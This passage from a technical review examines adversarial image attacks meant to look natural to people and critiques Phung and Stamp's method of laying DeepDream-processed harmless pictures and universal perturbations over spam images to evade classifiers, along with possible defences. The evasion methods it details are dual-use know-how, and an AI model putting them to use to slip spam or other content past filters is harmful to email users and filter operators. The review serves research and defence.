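The style term compares which channels of a network tend to be active together in the two pictures, regardless of position, so it captures colours and textures but not layout. The content term keeps the original object recognisable, and λ sets the weight of the attack relative to appearance. In one example, the altered area is a price tag beside a revolver, and the classifier labels the image "toilet tissue". In another, posters on a wall make the classifier label a parked minivan "traffic light". The posters are visible, but people expect to see posters on a wall.

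Duan and colleagues showed single pictures to 130 people and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". Participants said yes to 80.7% of the camouflaged pictures, 77.3% of those from a standard attack with a limit of 16 grey levels, and 19.0% of those with a patch like Brown's. So people judged a large change in a suitable style natural about as often as a faint change over the whole object. But the study apparently included no unaltered photographs, so we don't know how often people would have called those natural. The researchers also left out every picture on which the attack had failed.

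Doan and colleagues use a whole object, a flower, as the disguise. They trained a generator on pictures of flowers and then searched its output for flowers that trigger a chosen class. Since the generator produces only flowers, every candidate looks like one. Some of these flowers made a face recognition network identify almost anyone as Barack Obama, with a success rate of up to 97%. On ImageNet, random flowers of about the same size raised the error rate only from 21% to 30% and didn't steer the errors to any chosen class, so the attack doesn't work just by covering part of the picture.

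They ran two studies with 250 people each, in which participants chose the patches that looked natural to them:

| Patches shown | Votes for "natural" (%) |
|---|---|
| *Study 1* | |
| Noisy patches from an earlier method, LaVAN | 0.4 |
| Patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues | 12.0 |
| Generated adversarial flowers | 90.0 |
| *Study 2* | |
| Generated adversarial flowers | 89.6 |
| Photographs of real flowers | 97.2 |

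This is the best evidence from a test on people that a patch can be disguised, since nobody who sees a natural-looking flower will think of Barack Obama. It is weaker evidence that the patches are inconspicuous, because participants saw the flowers in isolation rather than in the scenes where an attacker would put them. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that a flower can look out of place, and theirs worked well only when they covered more than a tenth of the picture.

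*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) disguises its changes to traffic signs as damage, and 32 people rated the altered signs about as realistic as real ones. Damage has an advantage over flowers as a disguise because people expect to see it on a sign.

Two further methods aim to make the changes imperceptible, and their user studies are stricter because people could compare the altered picture with the original. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, confined the changes to busy regions, because speckle stands out against a clear sky but not among leaves. They measured how busy each region is by the entropy of its grey levels. They then showed 35 people pairs of pictures for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical. Participants called the pairs identical much more often with this method than with a standard attack, and more than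 half the time overall, but less often than when the pictures really were identical. The paper concludes that people didn't perceive the altered pictures as different from the originals, but its own statistical test contradicts this.

When an untrained convolutional network is adjusted to reproduce a single picture, it picks up natural textures sooner than noise. In *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019) used such a network to redraw a photograph so that it fooled a classifier. People then saw the original next to two altered versions and chose the closer one. They chose the redrawn picture in 76% of comparisons with a deliberately strong attack. When the alternative came from the method of Carlini and Wagner, which directly minimises the size of the change, they chose that alternative in 78% of comparisons. The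 researchers suspect that redrawing loses some fine detail.

Natural texture can evidently also make an attack more robust without making it harder to see. After rotations of up to half a degree, the redrawn pictures still fooled VGG-19 45% of the time, compared with 5% for Carlini and Wagner's method.

### Pictures made with diffusion models

Since about 2023, much of this work has moved to diffusion models. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) give the usual reason, which is that limits on pixel changes don't match what people notice. A diffusion model can instead keep the whole picture close to ordinary photographs while a classifier's gradient pushes it towards the wrong label.

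Such pictures often lack natural-looking features of the target class. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an ordinary classifier steers the model, the result is typically a good picture of the original class plus a tiny perturbation. The model makes the picture look natural, but it is the perturbation that fools the classifier. DeepDream's random shifts and octaves address the same problem, and *NatADiff* has a similar remedy. It averages the classifier's response over several transformed copies of the picture and steers the model towards pictures that combine both classes. Visible features of the target class then appear, and the pictures fool other networks more often. By the definition of Casper and colleagues, however, such features make a picture less disguised.

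*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test on people. It defines an attack as imperceptible if people's average ratings of altered and unaltered pictures differ by no more than a set tolerance. Showing this requires an equivalence test, since an ordinary significance test may find no difference only because the study was too small.

After checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention, 346 people each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack. They used a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the tolerance was 0.2.

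| Attack | Type | Success against the network (%) | Rating, altered | Rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

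AdvPP had the smallest gap of the six, but it was still more than five times the tolerance, and AdvPP rarely fooled the network. SemanticAdv, which only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, did about as well with people as the newer ACA.

Two conditions of the study made the attacks easier to notice. Participants had learned about common manipulations and were looking for them, so the results don't show whether an unsuspecting person would have noticed anything. The attacked network was also adversarially trained, which forces an attacker to make larger changes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a more favorable result for DiffAttack, though from only eight participants. They judged its pictures to be original 57% of the time, far below the 91.5% for unaltered pictures but above the three other attacks tested, which got less than 20%.

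Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the human raters. Standard measures of image quality ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order, with NCF first, although people spotted it most easily. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, did better. It gave negative ratings to most altered pictures from five of the attacks, but recognised only 29% of AdvPP's. This is a problem for any claim of disguise that relies on networks to judge images, including Casper and colleagues' claim.

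The more recent *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) does not require the change to be imperceptible. Something else in the picture may look strange, as long as people can recognise the main subject and it looks undamaged. The method adds a second object, the carrier, to the background. At each step, it scales the whole change to a fixed size, so a larger change in one region leaves less for the others. Suppose the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the picture. The subject's share of the change is then 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6. If a carrier adds a gradient of length 12, the share falls to 3/√(3² + 4² + 12²) ≈ 0.23.

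In a blinded study, people still saw the subject as the main content of successful attacks. The attacks also transferred better to other networks when the carrier looked more like the target class. In the extreme case, the carrier is an object of the target class, so the picture contains both the subject and that object, and the target is not hidden. A classifier that returns the target label for such a picture has picked the less prominent object, which is a milder mistake than labeling a tie-dye pattern a toaster.

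### What a dreamed image could hide

The changes DeepDream makes to an image at its default settings are clearly visible, but they might still be inconspicuous in the right place. The brush strokes that come from a low layer could pass for an ordinary photo filter, while eyes in the sky probably could not. The posters and price tags of Duan and colleagues suggest that the setting matters as much as the pattern, but none of the studies above tested dreamed images on people.

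Whether a dreamed image can be disguised depends on what the program increases. The whole-layer objective has no target class, so there is nothing to disguise. Increasing a class score tends to bring out whatever the network associates with the class. When that includes the visible features people look for, as with the bananas in *Inceptionism*, people can recognize the class too. A disguise can arise by accident when the network has learned something unexpected. For example, a bare forearm would be a very good disguise if it were enough to trigger "dumbbell".

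Calling a pattern disguised tells us almost nothing about it when the target is a class such as "not spam". Harmless pictures have no common appearance, so people wouldn't recognise that class in any pattern, however it was made.

Evasion is the most plausible of the four for a dreamed image, because an attacker needs to raise the score of a filter's harmless class. This does not show whether the effect persists when someone lays the dreamed pattern over a different picture or submits it to a different filter.

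The methods in this section are all meant to control how the result looks to a person, and each uses an imperfect substitute for human judgment: a distance to a tie-dye pattern, a discriminator, a style, or a generator that draws only flowers. DeepDream's objective, ½‖a(x)‖², has no such term. Its octaves and random shifts do affect what people see, but they make the network's patterns larger and easier to recognise, which is useful for studying the network but not for hiding the patterns.

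## The image-spam study: dreamed non-spam features laid over spam

To judge whether DeepDream helped Phung and Stamp get spam images past a filter, we need to know which image features such filters use and how well they detect spam mixed with harmless pictures that haven't been processed with DeepDream.

### From extracting text to classifying pictures

Image spam is bulk email that carries its message inside a picture, where a filter that checks only the email's text can't find it. Filters first responded with optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from pictures. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) studied this approach. Spammers then distorted the text to defeat OCR. According to *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues), spammers also varied each copy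 of an image at random, so filters could no longer rely on finding exact copies of known spam.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much the distortion helped spam get past SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. SpamAssassin applies many rules to each email, adds up their scores and labels the email spam if the total exceeds 5. Its OCR rule adds 3 points if it finds a listed keyword in a picture. The researchers replaced the pictures in 1,779 real spam emails with one that contained several of these keywords. They then distorted this picture in three ways, including cutting thin lines through the letters.

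At the strongest setting, chosen so that people could still read the text, the OCR rule caught none of the pictures for two of the three distortions. The best configuration of SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails, because other rules classified the email's text and checked online blacklists. An attack can defeat one part of a filter completely and still fail to get most of the spam through, and this may also be true of attacks on image classifiers.

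Other researchers classified images by their visual features instead of trying to extract the text. Mehta, Gupta and Nejdl reached about 98% accuracy this way. In *Image Spam Analysis*, Annadatha (2016) took 21 measurements of each image, such as the number of edges and the variance of each colour channel. A support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier than a deep neural network, used these measurements to label 96% of test images correctly.

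The variance of a single colour channel was nearly enough on its own to tell spam from harmless images, with an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen spam image gets a higher spam score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The task was this easy because spam and harmless images differed in simple ways. Spam images were mostly computer-generated. Chavda, Potika and colleagues report in *Support Vector Machines for Image Spam Analysis* that they typically had less noise than harmless images, less variation in brightness, and more but shorter edges. A classifier could therefore do well on such data without recognising any words.

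### Test sets that mix spam with harmless pictures

Annadatha made a harder test set by reducing these differences. The 1,029 new spam images had added backgrounds and noise, and colours closer to a photograph's. The best SVM labelled 76% of the test images correctly.

Chavda and colleagues found a simpler and more effective method. They extracted the content of each spam image, which was mostly text, and laid it over a harmless picture. Their SVM had scored 97% and 98% on two sets of real email images, but it scored 68% on the new set and wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless pictures. They also had a program sort real spam, harmless images and the new spam into three groups, using measurements of each image but not its label. One group contained 648 of the 810 new spam images, 606 harmless images and no real spam.

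Sharmin, Di Troia and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2020, tried neural networks on the same images. Their multi-layer perceptron had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and their convolutional network had three convolutional layers. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | Real spam images | Spam text over harmless pictures |
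|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 95.6 | 66.1 |
| Convolutional network | 99.0 | 67.7 |

Guessing would give about 50%. The networks did this badly on the mixed images even though they had trained on images of the same kind. So ordinary pictures behind the text were already a serious problem for the classifiers that Phung and Stamp later attacked.

### The ingredients of the attack

Phung and Stamp used two datasets. The first, called ISH after the Image Spam Hunter project that collected it, has 928 spam and 830 non-spam images. The second, called MD for "modified Dredze", is the mixed set made by Chavda and colleagues, with 810 spam and 784 non-spam images. Phung and Stamp trained the perceptron and the convolutional network of Sharmin and colleagues on each dataset, which gave them four classifiers to attack.

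All four classifiers receive a picture shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and a map of its edges. If the original is 400 pixels wide, each pixel in the shrunken picture replaces a block of about 12 by 12. The text of an advertisement is unreadable at that size, so the classifiers can use only colour, layout and coarse texture.

A spammer normally can't inspect the filter, so Phung and Stamp computed their attacks on four substitute networks that accept 400-by-400-pixel pictures, then shrank the altered pictures and gave them to the original classifiers. The substitutes had the same training data as the originals and the same designs, apart from extra layers that shrink the picture. A spammer attacking a commercial filter would know neither the training data nor the design, so this is an unusually easy case of transfer.

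Phung and Stamp began the attack by running DeepDream on the harmless pictures to strengthen features typical of non-spam. They used a convolutional network and raised both its non-spam output and the activations of the convolutional layer with the most weights. They expected the strengthened features to partly survive the shrinking, which can destroy a fine adversarial pattern.

They then averaged the dreamed pictures in groups of four to concentrate the features in fewer images. They avoided larger groups because these might be too noisy. This produced 392 grey pictures, half from each dataset, which they called natural perturbations.

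Each spam image received a random one of these blends. A Grad-CAM class activation map masked the blend so that it covered only part of the image. This was supposed to keep the text legible and leave the most important regions for the last component, a universal perturbation.

Phung and Stamp compared four attacks and chose the universal perturbation, mainly because the same pattern can be applied to every spam image and is fairly quick to compute.

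### What happened to the classifiers

The table gives the accuracy of the four classifiers on altered spam images, in per cent. Lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Alteration | Perceptron, ISH | Convolutional, ISH | Perceptron, MD | Convolutional, MD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamed blend alone | 80.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 75.3 | 88 |
| Universal perturbation alone | 98.7 | 49.9 | 94.3 | 8.4 | 63 |
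| Both | 72.2 | 50.4 | 78.7 | 23.7 | 56 |

On average, the universal perturbation causes most of the drop in accuracy, and adding the blend lowers accuracy by a further 7 points. The blend's effect varies by classifier. Compared with the universal perturbation alone, it lowers the accuracy of the two perceptrons by 26.5 and 15.6 points. It makes no real difference to the convolutional network trained on ISH, and it weakens the attack on the one trained on MD, raising accuracy by 15.3 points.

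This is the opposite of what we would expect from Phung and Stamp's explanation. The features came from convolutional networks of the same design, trained on the same datasets. If the blend works by adding what such a network has learned about harmless images, it should affect the convolutional classifiers most. But the ISH convolutional classifier still scored 98.8% on spam with the blend alone.

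The perceptrons may have reacted to changes in brightness rather than to the dreamed features. A perceptron gives every pixel position its own weight, so a grey overlay that changes the brightness of large areas can shift its score a lot, whatever the overlay shows. This is only one possible explanation, and Phung and Stamp didn't test it.

Chance could also explain some of these results. Phung and Stamp computed new universal perturbations for the blended images, and they attribute the large differences between classifiers partly to the use of a single pattern for all images. A second pattern made in the same way might have given quite different figures, so the 15-point loss on the last classifier and the gains on the perceptrons may have little to do with the blend. Repeating the attack with several patterns would show how much the figures usually vary.

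### Missing baselines

The drop in these scores is hard to measure because Phung and Stamp don't tabulate their classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. They say only that it was within roughly 7% of the figures published by Sharmin and colleagues. For the MD dataset, those figures were 66.1% and 67.7%, and several of the scores under attack are higher than that.

The likely reason is that the two numbers measure different things. Sharmin and colleagues measured accuracy on spam and harmless images together, while Phung and Stamp apparently measured it only on altered spam images. A classifier that labels everything spam would get about 50% on the first measure and 100% on the second. About 51% of the MD images are spam, so a classifier with 66.1% accuracy could be recognising anything from a third of the spam to all of it. The 98.4% for the MD perceptron might mean that the blend had no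 effect, or that it made spam easier to recognise.

The ISH dataset allows a better guess. A classifier with an overall accuracy of 99.0% on its images must recognise at least 98% of the spam. If Phung and Stamp's convolutional network was about that good, the blend alone had no effect on it. The ISH perceptron probably got worse, since an overall accuracy of 95.6% requires recognising at least 92% of the spam, and it scored 80.1% with the blend.

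The scores may not be shares of correctly labelled images. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took over four minutes per image, Phung and Stamp used only 28 images and report an accuracy of 49.6% on the ISH convolutional network. No share of 28 images equals 49.6%, since 13 correct labels would give 46.4% and 14 would give 50%. They also discuss how accuracy is distributed across images, although a single image's label is either right or wrong. They may have averaged the classifier's confidence in the correct label instead.

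They infer that the universal perturbation brought the AUC of the attacked classifiers close to 0.5, which is also hard to reconcile with the table. If the ISH perceptron still recognised 98.7% of altered spam, an AUC of 0.5 would require it to label at least half of the harmless images as spam too, which a classifier with an accuracy near 95.6% wouldn't do.

### The claim to beat other attacks

Phung and Stamp state in their abstract that the combined attack outperforms existing attacks in accuracy reduction, computation time and perturbation distance. We can check this claim against their tables. The figures below are averages over the four classifiers, and the distance is the L2 distance. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label.

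| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per image | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 71.0 | 0.14 | 10,197 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 72.9 | 258.9 | 9,860 |
| DeepFool | 67.1 | 15.6 | 10,356 |
| Universal perturbation | 62.8 | 4.0 | 10,443 |
| Universal perturbation with dreamed blend | 56.3 | 5.3 | 10,443 |

The claim about accuracy holds only for the average. The combined attack gives the lowest accuracy on just one of the four classifiers, the ISH perceptron. On the MD perceptron, it reduces accuracy to 78.7%, while the fast gradient sign method reduces it to 69.7% and the Carlini and Wagner attack to 75.6%. On the ISH convolutional network, the fast gradient sign method reduces accuracy to 36.2%, compared with 50.4% for the combined attack. On the MD convolutional network, both DeepFool and the plain universal perturbation reduce accuracy more than the combined attack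 does.

The claim about time is wrong as stated. The combined attack is about 50 times faster than the Carlini and Wagner attack, but it is slower than the plain universal perturbation and nearly 40 times slower than the fast gradient sign method. This may matter little in practice, since five seconds per image is acceptable and the blends can be prepared in advance.

The distances don't support the claim either. Three of the other attacks have smaller average distances, and the fourth has practically the same one. Phung and Stamp make a more modest claim in their conclusion, which their tables do support. They say their attack reduces accuracy about as much as Carlini and Wagner's, if not more, and is much more computationally efficient.

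### What the distances mean per pixel

The mean distances for individual classifiers run from about 9,000 to 11,500, and those for the combined attack from 9,441 to 11,392. They must be on the scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 the largest possible distance between two grey pictures of 400 by 400 pixels is 400. Dividing a distance by the square root of the number of pixel values gives a typical change per value:

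typical change = L2 distance / √(number of pixel values)

Phung and Stamp don't say whether they measured grey or colour pictures. If the pictures were grey, each has 160,000 values, and the combined attack changes them by a root mean square of about 24 to 28 levels. If they were in colour, each has 480,000 values, and the change is about 14 to 16 levels. The root mean square is at least as large as the ordinary average. Both ranges exceed the limit of 10 levels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set for a universal perturbation. A person comparing the original with the altered picture would probably see the difference, particularly on the plain background of a typical spam image.

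The distances look suspicious. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool are both designed to keep the distance small, so they should produce much smaller distances than a single large step of the fast gradient sign method. Yet the averages for all five attacks lie within 6% of each other. The datasets differ more, with distances 17% to 25% larger on ISH than on MD for every attack.

Adding the blend should also have increased the distance, because it lays part of another picture over the spam image, but the average does not rise. One explanation is that a processing step shared by all the attacks, such as resizing or a change of colour format, accounts for most of the measured distance. Another is that Phung and Stamp measured the combined attack from the image that already had the blend on it, although their table describes the distance as that from the original images. Either way, the distances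 are poor evidence of how visible each attack is.

### How much the dreaming contributed

A natural perturbation combines ordinary non-spam pictures with the changes that DeepDream made to them. Phung and Stamp never tested the effects of the two separately. A control would blend the same pictures in groups of four without dreaming them first, then apply the same mask and strength. If accuracy fell by the same amount, DeepDream would have contributed nothing to the drop.

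There is good reason to suspect that the dreaming contributed little. Phung and Stamp used 64 steps with a step size of 0.001, but they don't give the pixel scale or say whether the program rescaled the gradient at each step. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the program rescaled the gradient to an average size of 1, much as the original DeepDream code does, each step would change a pixel by 0.001 × 255 ≈ 0.26 grey levels on average. Over 64 steps, that could add up to about 16 levels if each pixel kept moving in the same direction, whereas the default run of the original code can reach 60 levels.

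If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, the same calculation would give a total change of at most 0.064 levels, which disappears when the picture is saved with whole-number values. Without rescaling, the size of the change would depend on the gradient, which can be very large or very small. The gradient of the non-spam output is likely to be small, because this output is a probability p and its gradient is that of the raw score multiplied by p(1 − p). For a picture that the network already labels non-spam with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at 50% confidence.

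Most of the change may therefore have come from the other objective, the convolutional layer. In Sharmin and colleagues' network, the third and last convolutional layer has the most weights. Raising the activations of a whole layer strengthens everything it detects in the picture, including patterns that count as evidence of spam. The method is meant to add non-spam features, but this objective is not specific to them.

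Averaging weakens the dreamed changes further. Each picture contributes a quarter of the blend, so if the changes to the four pictures are unrelated, the combined change is typically half as large as the change to one of them. A total change of 16 levels would shrink to 8, while light and dark areas within each photograph can differ by 100 levels or more.

The nearest existing evidence on undreamed pictures is the MD dataset, on which the networks of Sharmin and colleagues did badly. The comparison is imperfect because the MD images use whole pictures as backgrounds, and because those classifiers were trained on the mixed images rather than being first exposed to them in an attack. But its results show that ordinary pictures can cause large errors without any dreaming.

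Phung and Stamp suggest, based on averaged class activation maps, that their method outperforms the one used to create the MD dataset. The regions that contributed most to the classification were concentrated near the top and bottom of the original spam images but spread more evenly across the altered ones. From this, they conclude that the altered images are much closer to non-spam in their natural features.

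That conclusion doesn't follow from the maps. An activation map shows where the evidence for a label is, but not what it is, and using a different blend on every image would spread the regions out on average whatever the blends contained. The maps also came from images that already had the universal perturbation added, which could have spread the regions out by itself. A comparison with averaged maps for real harmless images would at least have shown whether those are evenly spread too.

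### Where the blend went

Phung and Stamp give two conflicting accounts of which parts of a spam image received the blend. They write in their description of the procedure that they removed the blend from the regions where the class activation map is highest, so that the universal perturbation could work there, but in their description of the implementation that only the areas with the highest activation contain the blend. Their introduction and conclusion fit the first account better.

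The two versions would work for different reasons. The areas with the highest activation led the network to its label, normally "spam". A blend placed there may hide the evidence of spam, and a plain grey rectangle might also do this. Covering these areas could also make the advertisement hard to read. A blend placed everywhere else leaves the evidence of spam intact and must add enough evidence of non-spam to outweigh it, which is closer to the stated idea.

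There is little reason to leave room for the universal perturbation, because Phung and Stamp add it last, over the whole image, so a blend underneath can't cover it. The blend could still interfere by changing how the network responds to the perturbation. The results for the MD convolutional network are consistent with this but don't establish it.

### What a "non-spam" neuron can learn

A "banana" output neuron can respond to yellow curved shapes, but it is less clear what a "non-spam" neuron should respond to, because the label only means that a picture isn't spam.

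The classifiers of Sharmin and colleagues end in a single neuron. It turns a raw score z into the probability of spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability of non-spam is 1 − p, which is the same formula with −z in place of z. Phung and Stamp trained the network used for dreaming with the two labels swapped, so that raising its output would favour non-spam. The swap reverses the sign of z, but it doesn't create separate non-spam features. A picture can become more "non-spam" by gaining evidence against spam or by losing evidence for it.

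A lost feature is no use in an overlay. Suppose a network measures the amount of sharp text edges t and the amount of colour variation v, each between 0 and 1, and computes z = 4t − 3v:

| Picture | t | v | z | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| Harmless photograph | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| The photograph after dreaming | 0.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
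| Spam image with the dreamed photograph laid over it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.89 |

Dreaming removes the last text-like edges from the photograph and increases its colour variation. The overlay can add this variation to the spam image, but the spam's text remains. In this example, even the greatest possible variation would leave the probability of spam at 0.65. To bring it below 0.5, the overlay would have to cover or blur the text, which a spammer wants people to read. In a real network, colour variation could offset more of the evidence from text, which would help the attacker.

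In the ISH dataset, non-spam images do have some visible features in common. Measurements by Chavda and colleagues and by Annadatha show that harmless images tend to have the colours, noise and brightness variation of photographs, and spam images tend not to. A network trained on them can learn to tell photographs from computer graphics. Its natural features of non-spam are then mostly those of photographs, which photographs already have in abundance without DeepDream.

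This works less well in the MD dataset, where the spam text lies over harmless pictures. Both classes have photo-like features, so the main difference is the text on the spam images. A non-spam neuron trained on these images can learn little except the absence of that text, so dreaming can add little.

Real email is more mixed. Listík, Šedivý and Hlaváč, in *Email Image Spam Classification based on ResNet Convolutional Neural Network*, studied the traffic of Email.cz, the largest free email provider in the Czech Republic. Newsletters made up 53% of emails, and 99% of the newsletters contained images. Many harmless pictures are therefore advertisements, so a filter that treated photographs as harmless and graphics as spam would make many mistakes.

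The users of Email.cz didn't fully agree on the labels either. They could mark an email as spam or as an advertisement, or reverse either label, and Listík and colleagues assigned these reactions to the images in the email. For images with more than one reaction, the most common label accounted for only 75% of reactions on average. Some people evidently want the newsletter that others report as spam. The pixels can't determine the label in such cases, and a network trained on these labels has to use whatever visual differences remain.

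A filter can avoid part of the problem by using specific categories for the content it should block. *Spam Images in Messaging* (2025), a dataset for filtering pictures in multimedia phone messages, has categories such as alcohol and drugs, so a neuron for alcohol can learn bottles and glasses. Images outside the blocked categories still form a leftover class, though, and an attacker who wants to imitate that class faces the same difficulty.

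### People, newer filters and later work

Phung and Stamp say that their procedure keeps the text legible, but they show one finished example and didn't test whether people could read the text or would find the images suspicious. A spam image that gets through the filter is useless if the recipient can't read it, and a murky grey picture behind an advertisement might put people off. They could easily have asked participants to copy out the text and say whether the image looked odd. Running OCR on the altered images would have been easier still, and would have shown whether an older kind of filter could catch what the newer kind missed.

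They also didn't test a complete email filter. The results from SpamAssassin suggest that other rules would stop much of the spam even if the image classifier failed every time. The image classifiers were small even for 2021. Listík and colleagues had already used a 152-layer ResNet, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, to extract 2,048 numbers from each image, and added a small network to classify them. Depending on the dataset, this system scored between 95% and 99% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed spam and false alarms.

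Listík and colleagues also judged that the public image-spam datasets were no longer representative, and that the problem in its original form was less urgent because filters could now detect it. Their own dataset covers 778,768 images from one week of real traffic in 2017, but to protect privacy they published only the 2,048 numbers for each image. Researchers can train a classifier on these numbers, but the attack lays a dreamed blend over the pictures themselves, so they can't test it on the largest realistic dataset.

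Researchers have largely continued to use the old images. *Advancing Image Spam Detection* (Jamil, Mihajloska Trpcheska and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers on a selection from a set of 928 spam images and over 800 harmless ones. The best, a ResNet with 50 layers, reached an AUC of 0.99. It was then 98% accurate on what the paper describes as a different dataset, with 930 spam and 811 harmless images. The counts are so close that the second set may well be another copy of the first, in which case the model had already seen some of the images in training. The study included no adversarial images.

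Phung and Stamp promised to make their altered images freely available as a challenge for other researchers. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of their attack or a test of another filter on their dataset. The comparison with undreamed blends also remains to be done, and would only require repeating the attack with the same harmless pictures but without the DeepDream step.

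## Detecting and resisting dreamed disguises

In 2021, Phung and Stamp knew of no spammer who used adversarial perturbations. They thought it highly likely that spammers would soon start, and in their conclusion they called it inevitable. Studies of the images attackers actually use have found much simpler methods.

### Images in real circulation

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about 4 million images from two Chinese social media sites and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements that got past at least one of four automatic detectors. The advertisers had blurred the pictures, added noise or texture, or removed the colour, which many detectors use to recognise skin. These edits are easy to see, but customers only have to recognise the picture and read the contact details. Of these advertisements, 35.6% got past all four detectors. The count left out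 every image that all four detectors caught, so this figure is not the edits' overall success rate.

Phishing websites imitate a company's site to steal passwords, so they too must look right to people while getting past detectors. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven image-based detectors on phishing sites from a collection of about 451,000, gathered between 2021 and 2023. They examined 6,000 of the detectors' failures by hand and found that attackers had, for example, removed a logo or a login form, or changed a logo's colour or lettering. The researchers also tested adversarial perturbations, but they made these themselves.

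*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by researchers and practitioners (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), makes the same point in its title. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Often there was no malicious attacker, or an attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found that simple edits made without gradients still change some decisions of three commercial image-moderation services, and they advise companies to use such services as one of several layers.

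None of these studies reports an attacker using DeepDream. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because the researchers weren't looking for it and couldn't tell from a murky photograph behind an advertisement how someone had made it. But spammers have little reason to use it. They would have to collect harmless images, train a surrogate, run the ascent and hope that the result transfers to the real filter, while blurring a picture takes seconds.

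### Training on blended images

If spammers started using dreamed blends, a filter's operator could make similar ones, label them "spam" and add them to the training set. This defense relies on future attacks resembling the training examples. Casper and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against their patches, but warn that training on one kind of attack doesn't guarantee protection against others.

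Another reason for doubt is that Sharmin and colleagues' networks did badly on the MD dataset even after training on similar images, probably because the text is unreadable at 32 by 32 pixels. Training on more blended examples wouldn't make the text readable, though a larger input might.

### Restoring or shrinking the image

Another defence leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean each image first. Phung and Stamp cite a 2019 study by Jianguo Jiang and others, who put a restoration network in front of a spam-image classifier. On attacked images, this raised the classifier's precision from 10.2% to 81.8% on average.

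The method depends on the restoration network being able to separate the added pattern from the original picture. Speckle should be fairly easy to recognise because it looks unlike anything in a typical advertisement. A dreamed blend, however, consists of altered photographs, and many legitimate newsletters contain photographs. A network trained to remove speckle would probably leave the blend in place, and one that removed photographic backgrounds would damage harmless images. Restoration might still stop most of Phung and Stamp's combined attack, since the universal perturbation caused most of the drop in accuracy.

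Phung and Stamp left testing defences to future work. They planned to try subtracting a predicted perturbation, and also defensive distillation, which trains a pair of networks so that an attack is unlikely to fool both. Distillation looks unpromising, because they describe Carlini and Wagner's attack as effective against distilled networks.

Ji and colleagues recommend scaling and denoising images before classification. Shrinking an image removes fine speckle and leaves coarse patterns almost untouched. When a picture is shrunk from 400 to 32 pixels across, each new pixel is the average of about 156 old ones. If speckle randomly raises or lowers each old pixel by 8 grey levels, the changes mostly cancel, and the average typically moves by 8/√156 ≈ 0.64 levels. A blend that brightens all of those old pixels by 8 levels still brightens the new pixel by 8.

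An attacker can also plan for the shrinking. Phung and Stamp's substitute networks included it as their first step, so the gradient pointed toward changes that would survive it. Random crops and rotations have a similar weakness. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, they undid most adversarial bugs but hardly any ordinary adversarial examples.

### Spotting a dreamed image

An email provider could try to detect dreamed images with a classifier like the one Geirhos and colleagues built into their misleading network. That classifier distinguished photographs from images made by gradient ascent with 99.49% accuracy.

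Even at this accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if dreamed images were rare. Suppose that 100 images in a million are dreamed and that the detector gets 0.51% of each kind wrong. It would catch all but about one of the dreamed images, but it would also flag about 5,100 ordinary ones, so only one flagged image in 52 would be dreamed. The provider could use a flag as one piece of evidence but couldn't block an image on the flag alone.

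Dreamed blends would also be harder to recognise than the images in that test. Those images started from noise, while Phung and Stamp's started from real non-spam images. The averaging, masking and overlaying that followed the dreaming can weaken or hide its traces. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test their classifier on images like these.

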